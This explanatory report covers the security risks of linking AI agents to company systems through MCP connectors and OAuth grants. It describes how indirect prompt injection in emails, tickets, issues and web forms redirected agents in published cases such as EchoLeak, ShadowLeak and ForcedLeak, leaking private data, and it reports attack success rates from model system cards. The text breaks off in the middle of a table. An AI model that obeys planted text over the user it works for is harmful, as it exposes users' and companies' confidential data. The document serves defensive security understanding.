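# AI Agents and Connectors in Companies: Security Risks and the Evidence on Incidents

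## How does an AI assistant reach a company's internal systems?

A company's email, files, source code and customer records usually sit in separate systems, each with its own login. Companies now use connectors to link AI assistants to those systems, so that an employee can ask one program to read from several of them and, increasingly, to change things in them. The assistant does this with permission that an employee or an administrator has granted. Most of the security questions about connectors concern whose permission a request uses and what text the AI model reads while handling it.

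### From answering to acting

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A plain chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, so if it gets a refund policy wrong, the mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) say that this ability to use external tools turned text generators into agents.

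The model has no network connection of its own, so it acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, for example to search for a particular customer's open tickets. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, performs the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either calls another tool or finishes.

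An assistant is a product that runs on such a model. Examples include Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini and Codex. The same assistant can be a chatbot in one conversation and an agent in the next, depending on whether it has tools to call. Some products split work among several agents that pass tasks, messages or results to one another. This is called a multi-agent system, and the agent that divides and assigns the work is the orchestrator.

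Much of the software that companies call internal is software as a service (SaaS), business software that a vendor runs and customers use over the internet. The ticketing system where a support team logs complaints, for example, may well run on another firm's computers. A connector between an assistant and that system then links two outside suppliers on the company's behalf.

### The Model Context Protocol

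Without a common standard, the maker of each assistant would have to write separate code for every system its customers use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, gives assistants a single way to find and call outside tools. A vendor can still bypass MCP and build a connector directly on another product's programming interface.

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) originally had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same machine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Rival products adopted it within a year. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the adopters. That announcement, of 9 December 2025, transferred MCP to the new foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation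 that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The project's maintainers kept control of its technical direction and released the current version on 28 July 2026. Each request now carries what the server needs to process it, according to the release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The new version drops the opening handshake and the session that older accounts of MCP describe.

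A connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) involves three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that the employee uses. The MCP server is a program that gives assistants access to a system's data or functions. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it then connects to a server for local files.

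The client first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model, either all at once or as needed. The model uses this text to choose which tool suits a request, but the employee may never see it.

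Once the model has written a call, the host passes it to the right client, which sends it to the server. The server carries out the call, for instance by querying a database, and returns the result, often as text. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Besides tools, servers can offer resources, such as the contents of a file, and prompts, which are reusable templates for instructing the model.

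Two features of this design are important for security. First, whoever writes the server also writes the tool descriptions, and Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model treats these as trusted context. Second, the list of tools can change after the employee has connected the server.

The other is how much discretion the model has. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without an employee picking each one. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the host show the inputs before sending them. Because these are only recommendations, an application can follow the standard and still let calls through without asking anyone.

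### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the employee's own machine. The host starts it like any other program and exchanges text with it directly, and the server typically serves only that host. A remote server runs on another party's computers, often those of the vendor whose data it provides, and typically serves many clients over the internet.

The word "local" describes where the program runs, but the data may still leave that machine. A local server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, still has to contact GitHub. A local file server hands file contents to the host, which passes them to the model, and the models behind the big commercial assistants generally run in the AI vendor's data centres. A local server also normally starts with the rights of the employee who launched it, so unless something confines it, it can open whatever that employee can open.

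### OAuth grants and stored keys

A connector must prove that it is allowed to access the data. The crudest way is to give it the employee's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this: the application has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the employee cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password for all of them. OAuth replaces the password with a grant, which is a user's or administrator's permission for one application to act in another. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) set out the present general form of OAuth. The 2026 text is a draft revision of that standard, and MCP's authorization rules for remote servers follow the draft.

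Suppose an employee wants to connect an assistant to the ticketing system. The assistant opens a browser window at the ticketing vendor's authorization server, which issues permissions. The employee logs in there, so the assistant never receives the password. A consent screen shows which application is requesting access and the scope, meaning the actions the permission will allow, such as reading or editing tickets. If the employee agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and, in most such set-ups, a refresh token.

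The client attaches the access token, a digital key, to every request. The system that holds the data checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which means anyone who holds it can use it, so access tokens are short-lived. In the worked example in the Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, the token lasts an hour.

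When the access token expires after an hour, the assistant sends a refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, without the employee logging in again or clicking anything. The vendor decides how long the refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention the option of keeping it valid as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, an assistant that checks the tickets every morning keeps its access until somebody withdraws it, even if the employee saw the consent screen only once, two years ago.

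How much protection scope gives also depends on the vendor. OAuth has no standard list of permissions, so each vendor defines its own. If the ticketing vendor offers only one permission, to read and edit everything, an employee who just wants a summary has to let the assistant edit as well.

Withdrawing a grant is called revocation, and it may not take effect everywhere at once. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires authorization servers that follow it to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens. This is because some access tokens contain all the information needed to check them, so the system that holds the data accepts them without contacting the authorization server. Such a token can keep working after revocation until it expires.

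An API key is the older and simpler arrangement. Someone generates a long string in the target system's settings and copies it to where the connector can read it. The key requires no consent screen and is not refreshed, so the connector sends the same string with every request until someone deletes the key or it expires. Many vendors let the key's creator restrict what it can do and set an expiry date, but the creator has to choose to do so. If a key belongs to a shared account, the target system's logs show the account but not the person behind the request.

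The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification directs local servers to take stored credentials from their environment, the settings a machine passes to a program when it starts. WorkOS, which sells login software, calls using an API key the correct approach for local servers. Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers, describes a GitHub server that reads the employee's personal access token from its environment and uses it to log in to GitHub. The OAuth rules apply to remote servers, but the protocol makes authorization optional overall.

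### One request from start to finish

For example, a support team uses a ticketing system and a team chat, both SaaS products, and each vendor runs a remote MCP server for its product. An employee has connected an assistant to both, with permission to read tickets and post messages. The conversation already includes a customer's name when the employee types, "summarise this customer's open tickets and post the summary to the team channel". The details vary by product, but the steps are roughly as follows.

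| Step | System contacted | Identity used | Text that enters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host fetches the lists of tools | Both vendors' MCP servers | The employee's, through a separate token for each vendor | Tool names, descriptions and input formats, in the vendors' words |
| The employee sends the request | The AI vendor's model service | The employee's account with the AI vendor | The AI vendor's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the request |
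| The model calls a tool that looks up the customer | The ticketing system, through its MCP server | The employee's, through the ticketing token | The customer's record, perhaps with a few near matches |
| The model calls a tool that fetches the open tickets | The ticketing system again | The same | The customer's own messages and colleagues' notes |
| The model drafts the summary | The AI vendor's model service | The employee's account with the AI vendor | Nothing from outside |
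| The model calls a tool that posts the summary, and the host may first ask the employee to confirm | The chat system, through its MCP server | The employee's, through the chat token, or in some products the connector's own account | A short confirmation or an error message |

The client attaches the tokens to the requests, so they don't need to appear in the model's text. The model chooses the tool and supplies the inputs. The ticketing system treats the request as coming from an application that the employee has authorised.

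Each system also checks permissions only for its own part of the task. The ticketing system confirms that the employee may read the tickets, and the chat system confirms that the employee may post in the channel. Neither can check whether everyone in the channel should see what the customer wrote. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) tested access controls for agents and found that permission checks on single calls cannot inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary input to a permitted destination. An employee who copied the summary by hand could make the same mistake, but would have had the text on screen first.

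### Indirect prompt injection

Most of the text in the fourth row of the table comes from outside the company. Anyone who can open a ticket can add text to the model's input, including instructions to the model.

Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text that someone has placed in a document, message or web page and treats it as an instruction. That person only needs a way to get text into something the agent will read, and does not need access to the assistant or the employee's account.

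Conventional software can be built to keep commands separate from data. When a well-written program looks up a customer called "Delete All Records Ltd", it passes the command and the name to the database separately, and the database never runs the name as a command. A language model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the tickets as one sequence of text, with no built-in separation between commands and data. Developers add markers that show where each part begins, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this training produces only a tendency, which can fail on wording unlike anything the model was trained on.

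Developers also could not simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because employees sometimes want those instructions followed. An employee who asks an agent to work through the checklist in a shared file wants it to do what the file says. If a customer's ticket asks for a reply in Spanish, the agent should follow that request when its task is to answer the customer, but treat it as data when its task is to count complaints. Whether a sentence is data or an instruction depends on what the employee meant, and the model has to infer that from text in which the two are mixed.

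Liu distinguishes the cause of an action from the authority for it. An agent may request an operation because a tool description recommends it, because a document contains a hidden instruction or because the employee asked, but none of these shows that the agent is authorized to carry it out. The client attaches the same token in all three cases, so checking the token alone does not reveal why the agent made the request.

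## What do Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini and Codex connect to, and why does that widen the attack surface?

An instruction hidden in a ticket can only make an agent do what its tools and access tokens allow, so the potential harm depends on what the company has connected. Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini and Codex can all read from a company's systems and make changes in them. They differ more in where the agent runs and whose account it uses. Google sells several products under the Gemini name, and Gemini Enterprise is the one with a catalogue of connectors for other firms' business software.

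| Product | What it connects to | Where it runs | Can it write? | Whose identity it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Services in Anthropic's directory, such as Slack, Google Drive and Linear, and any other MCP server | Anthropic's cloud, with some local servers on the user's machine | Yes, depending on the connector | The employee's account, or a credential that several people share |
| ChatGPT | Apps such as Google Drive, Slack, Gmail and GitHub, and custom MCP servers | OpenAI's cloud, with some plugins on the desktop only | Yes, in supported apps | The employee's account, or a connection that an administrator manages |
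| Codex | Code, MCP servers and the apps an employee has connected through ChatGPT | The developer's machine or OpenAI's cloud | Yes, including editing files and running commands | The developer's own sign-ins |
| Cursor | Code repositories, MCP servers, Slack, Linear, Sentry and PagerDuty | The developer's machine or Cursor's cloud | Yes, including opening pull requests | The developer's account, or a service account for some automations |
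| Gemini Enterprise | Email, files, code, tickets, customer records and more | Google's cloud | Yes, for many sources | The employee who signs in to each source |

### From reading to writing

Connectors have gained new powers month by month, as the dated actions in Google's documentation show. Google Cloud's *Connect a third-party data source* lists 19 sources as generally available, including Gmail, Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub, and more than 100 others in public preview. Gemini Enterprise has been able to send mail from an employee's Outlook account since 12 December 2025. In March 2026 it became able to merge pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. It could share OneDrive and SharePoint files with chosen recipients from September, and delete Salesforce customer records from October. Some connectors can still only read data. The one for Epic, a patient records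 system used by hospitals, arrived in November 2026 and can fetch lab results and clinical notes but cannot change them.

In spring 2026 OpenAI also added write actions to four ChatGPT connectors, according to its *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*. Some of the new actions needed different scopes, so OpenAI told administrators to review their approvals and reauthorize where necessary. A company that had approved the Notion connector to search its notes now had to decide whether ChatGPT should be able to write to Notion too. Companies can also connect their own MCP servers, and OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* confirms that these can write and modify data. Some ChatGPT plugins let users trade assets, but users have to confirm each transaction separately with the financial provider.

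Anthropic warns users that connecting a service gives Claude permission "to access and potentially modify data" within the limits of their own account. Administrators at companies using Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor can restrict what the connectors do, but the underlying permissions often cover more than a given task requires.

### Where the agent runs and what starts it

When an employee adds a custom remote connector in Claude Desktop, the request to the MCP server comes from Anthropic's cloud, not the employee's computer. The server therefore has to be reachable from the public internet, or the company has to let Anthropic's IP addresses through its firewall. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can also start local servers as processes on the user's machine. Gemini Enterprise works from the cloud. The configuration guide *Gemini Enterprise*, on Google's developer forum, describes live queries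 that go directly from Google's backend to the other vendor's API.

The two coding products, Codex and Cursor, can each run on a developer's machine or in the vendor's cloud, and their cloud defaults are nearly opposite. Codex keeps network access off unless someone enables it, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On a developer's machine, the operating system confines Codex's edits to the current workspace. In OpenAI's cloud, Codex can use passwords and keys while it sets up the environment, but the system removes them before the agent starts its task.

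A security team that approves Cursor approves both its cloud agents and the agent on developers' own machines, which has stricter defaults. The cloud agents have internet access by default and run every terminal command without asking. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that an attacker could trick the agent into uploading code to a malicious website. Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* states that, on the developer's own machine, Cursor asks before using MCP tools unless the user changes the setting.

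Cursor's *Cloud Agents* defends the open default by arguing that an agent cannot finish the job if it cannot run tests or reach other services. Much of what a developer needs is also on the internet. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it first let Codex's cloud agent go online, and it launched the feature switched off. In *Codex agent internet access*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) picked out prompt injection and data leaving the environment as the two risks that mattered in OpenAI's warning.

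Several of these agents can now run without a user starting them. A ChatGPT user can create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a pull request changes on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Cursor's *Automations* lists similar triggers, including new issues in Linear, a project tracker, and errors that Sentry records. When email is the trigger, an outsider can start the agent by sending a message to the right address, although an action that requires approval still waits for the user.

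### Whose account the agent uses

Most of these connections use an employee's identity. Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so an employee who cannot open a file in Google Drive cannot open it through Claude either. Gemini Enterprise users are asked to sign in and authorize each source, as Google Cloud's *Connect a data store to app and authorize Gemini Enterprise* describes. Codex users sign in to its apps through ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. Cursor's cloud agents need a separate OAuth sign-in from each user even when a team shares one MCP server, as Cursor's *Capabilities* explains.

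There are exceptions. A custom Claude connector that uses a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can reach, no matter who is using it. Some ChatGPT apps use a connection set up by an administrator. A Cursor automation runs either with its creator's sign-ins or as a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

The name that others see on an agent's work also depends on the action. A Cursor automation that runs as its creator opens pull requests under the creator's GitHub name, but it comments on GitHub as Cursor and posts to Slack as the Cursor bot. When an employee lets Claude use personal connectors in a team channel, Anthropic records Claude's actions under the employee's name.

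### How common these connections are

Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding and managing the software employees use, has measured some of these connections in its customers' systems. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Nudge saw at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organizations and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%. Both companies' integrations connected most often to Google Workspace. Anthropic's integrations reached further into business systems than OpenAI's, although slightly fewer organizations had adopted Anthropic's products.

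Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Across these organizations, agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of the organizations used two or more. Their security teams have to check more than one console, and each defines permissions differently. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them, or a connection that a team shares. An agent that a sales manager builds in the customer database can access whatever the manager can, and it may keep that access after the manager changes roles.

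All of these figures come from customers of one vendor, Nudge. Companies that pay for a tool to find unapproved software may well have more of it than others, and Nudge has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. In the 74%, a company where one employee has linked a calendar counts the same as one where everyone has linked their mail. The median of seven excludes organizations with no agents. Still, the data come from observed systems rather than from what managers remember or believe, so they are decent evidence that such connections are common among Nudge's customers. They don't show how many of the connections led to harm.

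### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

Connections arguably add more than their separate risks, because together they can give an agent access to private data, text that outsiders can write, and a way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* applies it to the systems that companies commonly connect.

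A company might give an agent access to its internal help articles and also let it read and answer customers' support tickets. Customers have no account on the help site, but if the model treats text in a customer's ticket as an instruction, it could fetch an internal article and include it in the reply. Both connectors would be working as their vendors intended. The problem is that the company wrongly trusted the ticket, and neither connector's settings would show this.

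Removing any one ingredient stops this kind of theft. Without the help articles, the agent has nothing confidential to pass on. If only colleagues can write the text it reads, the customer cannot steer it, though a malicious colleague still can. If the agent can draft a reply but cannot send it, the worst outcome is a bad draft on an employee's screen. The risk therefore jumps when someone switches on a connector that adds the last ingredient, even if the agent has run for months with the other two and no opportunity for theft.

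A single connector often supplies all three. PromptArmor reviewed nine common types, including email, calendars, shared files, team chat, code hosting and customer databases. All nine held sensitive data, could contain text from outsiders and let the agent take some action. Outsiders' text can arrive through routes that few employees think of as incoming mail, such as the title of a calendar invitation or a web form that feeds the sales database. However, PromptArmor's third criterion, taking an action, is broader than sending data to outsiders. Creating an issue in a tracker that only employees can see doesn't send anything to an outsider, so a company has to check who can read the result.

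A "read-only" tool can still send private data out. PromptArmor points out that a search tool has to send the search terms to whoever runs the service, so a query can carry private data even if no useful answer comes back. The products' built-in web browsing also widens the attack surface, because it brings in outsiders' text and sends requests out even before the company has enabled any connectors. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can use relevant information from a connected app in its web searches.

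Meta turned much the same reasoning into a design rule in October 2025, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input that the company cannot trust;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision, such as a person who approves the actions. The rule is broader than Willison's because its third property includes changing things. This means the rule also covers an outsider who wants to corrupt or delete records, which doesn't require a channel for sending data out.

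The rule's weak point is that it applies to each session separately. Cursor's automations keep notes from one run to the next by default, and Cursor warns that untrusted input could plant misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs. An agent might read a stranger's message on Monday, in a session with no private data, and open the customer database on Tuesday with Monday's notes still in memory. Each session would satisfy the rule on its own, so a company applying it would have to count the notes as untrusted input too.

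### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the underlying fault the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company's compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place to save debugging output. The compiler did have permission to change the file, so it overwrote the billing data.

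A connected agent is in the same position as the compiler. The customer who wrote the ticket cannot open the internal help articles, but the employee can, and the agent makes its requests with the employee's token. Liu describes this gap between what causes an action (here, the ticket) and what authorizes it (the employee's token).

In principle, Hardy's case has a clean fix, which is to make the user supply the permission along with the file name so that the compiler never uses its own authority for someone else's request. But that fix needs a separate request to attach the permission to, and a model receives the customer's demand mixed in with everything else it reads.

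Shared credentials create a second version of the fault, in which the person without authority is an employee. Suppose a company connects the assistant to its personnel system through a custom connector that uses one powerful key for everyone. A junior employee who could not log in to that system can now ask the assistant about salaries, and the connector will use the key to fetch them unless something else blocks the request. The employee may not realise that they aren't allowed to see this information.

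Some of the vendors' design choices make sense as defences against this. When a ChatGPT user shares an event-triggered task with a colleague, the colleague gets an independent copy that runs on the colleague's own connections. Cursor's pull request automations refuse most proposals from forks, which are copies of a repository that outsiders can make and edit. Cursor says this is because running outside code with the repository's permissions is not safe.

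### Counting the routes

Each system connected to an agent can add several routes for an attack. Suppose an agent has access to a company's email, ticketing system, file store and code repository. Outsiders can put text into all four. The agent can send data out through three of them, by writing an email, answering a ticket or sharing a file, but its access to the code is read-only. If a route is any pairing of a system where an instruction could come in with a system where data could go out, including pairings of a system with itself, there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes.

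Now the company adds a calendar. Outsiders can send invitations that the agent reads, and the agent can send invitations to outsiders, so the calendar joins both lists. There are now 5 × 4 = 20 routes, eight more than before, because the calendar pairs with every system already on the lists. Four of the new routes run from the older systems out through the calendar, three run from the calendar to the older exits, and one runs in and out through the calendar itself.

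| Arrangement | Systems with outsiders' text | Systems that can send outwards | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, tickets, files and read-only code | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The same, plus a calendar | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| The original four, with sending allowed only by email | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Removing the agent's sending rights reduces the number of routes. If the company goes back to the original four systems and stops the agent from answering tickets and sharing files, the agent can send only by email, which leaves 4 × 1 = 4 routes. It can still read everything it read before. Removing email sending as well would leave no routes, which is the trifecta argument in numbers. Web browsing lets the agent both read and send, so adding it to the original four systems creates as many new routes as the calendar did.

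This counts possible routes and does not measure how likely an attack is, so going from twelve routes to twenty does not raise the danger in proportion. A support inbox that anyone in the world can write to is probably a bigger risk than a shared folder open to two long-standing suppliers, yet each adds one to the same list. On any route, the model may ignore the planted text, or the employee may see a confirmation request and refuse it. The count also leaves out how much private data the agent can reach, and a company could halve its routes while giving the agent access to the payroll. A company can use the count to decide which permission to question first, and sending rights are often the easier ones to give up.

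### Employees already have this access

One objection is that companies already faced these risks before they had AI agents. A support worker combines all three ingredients, since they read strangers' messages, can open internal articles and can write to anyone. If Meta's rule applied to people, nobody could do that job unsupervised. Employees also fall for phishing, in which a false message tricks them into giving up a password or a file. Companies were also connecting SaaS products to one another long before they had AI agents.

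An agent that runs on an employee's account adds no new permissions, and Claude's settings can narrow an employee's access but never extend it. Broad scopes and access grants that remain after they are needed are old problems. Attackers who steal a connection's token don't need to fool a model. A company that had its permissions in order before it adopted AI starts in a much better position than one that didn't.

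An ordinary integration runs fixed code, so a stranger who fills in a web form cannot normally make it search the contracts folder. Agents are new in that the company gives the same kind of permission to software whose behaviour an outsider can influence by writing to it.

An agent also reads everything it is given. A phishing email works only if a person opens it, believes it and acts on it, and most people skim or delete most of what they receive. An agent that summarises a ticket reads all of it, including a long quoted thread at the bottom that few employees would read. An agent is therefore more likely than an employee to read malicious instructions written by an outsider, though this doesn't show that it is easier to fool.

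Connectors also change who chooses the data. An earlier edition of the telemetry report, which Nudge Security published in February 2026, found pasted text or uploaded files in 17% of prompts. In those cases, the employee chose what to share. With a connector, the model selects what to fetch, and it can search a file store in seconds, while a deceived employee would have to search by hand. Cursor's customers can run any number of cloud agents in parallel, so one mistaken instruction in a shared source could reach many agents before anyone notices the first one affected.

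Integrations have long had standing access, but it is fairly new for something that can act with an employee's full access. A Cursor cloud agent can wait up to 180 days for a reply in Slack or a comment on a pull request and then resume its task. Cursor also stores the cloud agents' sign-ins separately, so signing out of an MCP server on a laptop does not sign out the cloud agents.

When an agent uses its creator's access grant, the target system records the employee's name, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. Nudge warns that it is then hard to tell the person's actions from the agent's. Shared accounts caused similar trouble before AI, but investigators at least knew that the name in the log did not identify a particular person. With an agent, the log shows the name of a real employee who may not have been working at the time.

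## How can text in an email, ticket or document redirect a connected agent?

Indirect prompt injection uses the access an agent already has, so an outsider only has to get a message into a place the agent reads. The attack can take effect only once somebody gives the agent an ordinary task that involves reading the message.

Malicious instructions can sit unread for months before an agent encounters them. A sales enquiry containing them may arrive through a web form in March and stay in the customer database until June, when a manager asks an agent to summarise the quarter. The manager may never have seen the enquiry and has done nothing careless. Conventional mail filters offer little protection because they look mainly for infected attachments, forged senders and links to known bad sites, and a paragraph of ordinary prose contains none of these.

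Many kinds of business content can carry text that redirects an agent. PromptArmor's examples include comments from outside collaborators on a shared document, survey answers in a customer database and messages in Slack channels shared by two companies. Instructions can also reach a model through a tool's description or a message from another agent.

The outsider cannot control whether the agent retrieves the item containing the planted text, and the agent may miss it if the inbox holds thousands of others. But since 2025, security researchers have shown that planted text can redirect agents in products that companies use.

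### Published cases

On 11 June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The flaw let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot treated the outsider's email as if it came from the user, and it had access to the user's emails, spreadsheets and chats.

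The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim had told Microsoft about it in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and had completed the repair by the time Aim published. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a fix. He attributed part of the delay to the newness of the problem, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Willison (2025), however, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the flaw an extended variant of attacks already familiar from a dozen other products.

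Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, describes a test in which a user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and asked it to look through the issues on a public project. An issue filed by the researchers led the agent to read the user's private repositories and publicly post details from them, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. The attack involved no faulty code. The researchers had set up the account and repositories for the demonstration.

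Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant argues that many users allow every call and then stop watching. GitHub's server worked as intended, so GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching it. Invariant recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, for example one per session, and sells software that enforces such rules.

In August 2025, GitHub added a feature that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, meaning passwords, keys and other credentials. GitHub (2025) warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would therefore have missed the salary in Invariant's demonstration.

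ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes a report. If an employee had connected Gmail and asked the agent to research their inbox, an email from an outsider could make it send personal details from other messages to an outside server. The security firm Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrates the flaw only with Gmail, but argues that the same pattern applies to any connector that feeds text to the agent, including those for SharePoint, Outlook calendars, HubSpot and Microsoft Teams.

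In ForcedLeak, the text arrived through a form on a company's website. Salesforce's Agentforce product lets companies run agents on their Salesforce customer databases. Many Salesforce customers also use a feature that turns form submissions from potential buyers into sales records. Noma Security found that text in such a submission could make an agent send out customer data. According to SC Media, the data within reach included email addresses, sales pipeline information and historical records.

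According to a timeline from Nudge Security, Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, Salesforce deployed its fix on 8 September, and the finding became public on 25 September. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce said its patches stop Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Salesforce also had to secure a domain on its list of trusted destinations, because it had let the registration expire. Agentforce had therefore trusted that domain as well as the text in the stranger's form.

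In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two flaws that again let attackers in through forms. ShareLeak was in Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product companies use to build their own agents, and PipeLeak was in Salesforce's Agentforce. Both exposed customer data, according to TechTarget. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that both companies have patched their products. Salesforce also emphasised settings that put a person in the loop, but critics objected that this defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

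PipeLeak became public seven months after Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak. Both flaws were in the same product, and both attacks came through a form that outsiders could fill in. Microsoft 365 Copilot also had a similar flaw again. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, researchers disclosed SearchLeak, which exposed emails, SharePoint documents and codes for logging in to other services. This time the employee had to click on a link, but the link itself contained the attack, so the attacker didn't need to plant a document. Microsoft has patched this flaw too, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

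### How much the demonstrations prove

Willison saw the "lethal trifecta" in EchoLeak, and it also fits the other cases. The outsider needed only an email address, a public project or a web form, not an account at the target company. The measures vendors have described mostly control what data leaves. Salesforce restricted where data can be sent, and GitHub scans for credentials. Neither measure requires the model to get better at recognising planted instructions.

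Gruss thinks such repairs don't fix the main fault, which is that agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process". On this view, a lasting fix needs either models that separate instructions from data more reliably or mandatory controls in the applications around them. The recurring flaws in Copilot and Agentforce fit this argument, but two products are a small sample, and people also keep finding new flaws in large conventional programs.

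Vendors can fix a cloud service for all customers at once. Salesforce took six weeks to fix ForcedLeak and OpenAI about seven to fix ShadowLeak, and Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything about EchoLeak. The GitHub weakness that Invariant found is harder to fix because it comes from how a user combines an agent, a public project and private ones, and each company has to correct that combination itself.

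These cases show that the attacks are possible, but they provide little evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. Researchers choose a favourable set-up, keep working until an attack succeeds, and rarely publish results for products that resisted. Radware's first attempts against Deep Research failed because the agent identified them as malicious. After several rounds of revision, the team had a version that succeeded in every repeated test. A determined attacker could also revise, so the early failures are only partly reassuring. But the 100% success rate applies to one refined message, tested against one product before it was fixed.

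Severity scores don't fill this gap, because they rate how bad an attack would be if it happened. eSecurity Planet's coverage of SearchLeak doesn't discuss who discovered it, but the researchers behind all the other findings work for companies that sell AI security products or services. The vendors' patches confirm that the flaws were real, but researchers with something to sell have a reason to present the flaws as part of a large and growing danger.

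### How often current models follow planted instructions

AI developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Several cards from 2026 give the share of prompt injection tests in which the planted instruction worked, called the attack success rate. This rate means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt after a failure.

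Older figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show that repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. The slower rise suggests that attacks were much less likely to succeed in some scenarios than in others. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

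Newer figures are much lower. The coding test results in the table below come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's June system card. The browser and Gray Swan results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on the July card for Claude Opus 5. The GPT-5.6 results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which reports figures from an OpenAI update of 3 August.

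| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
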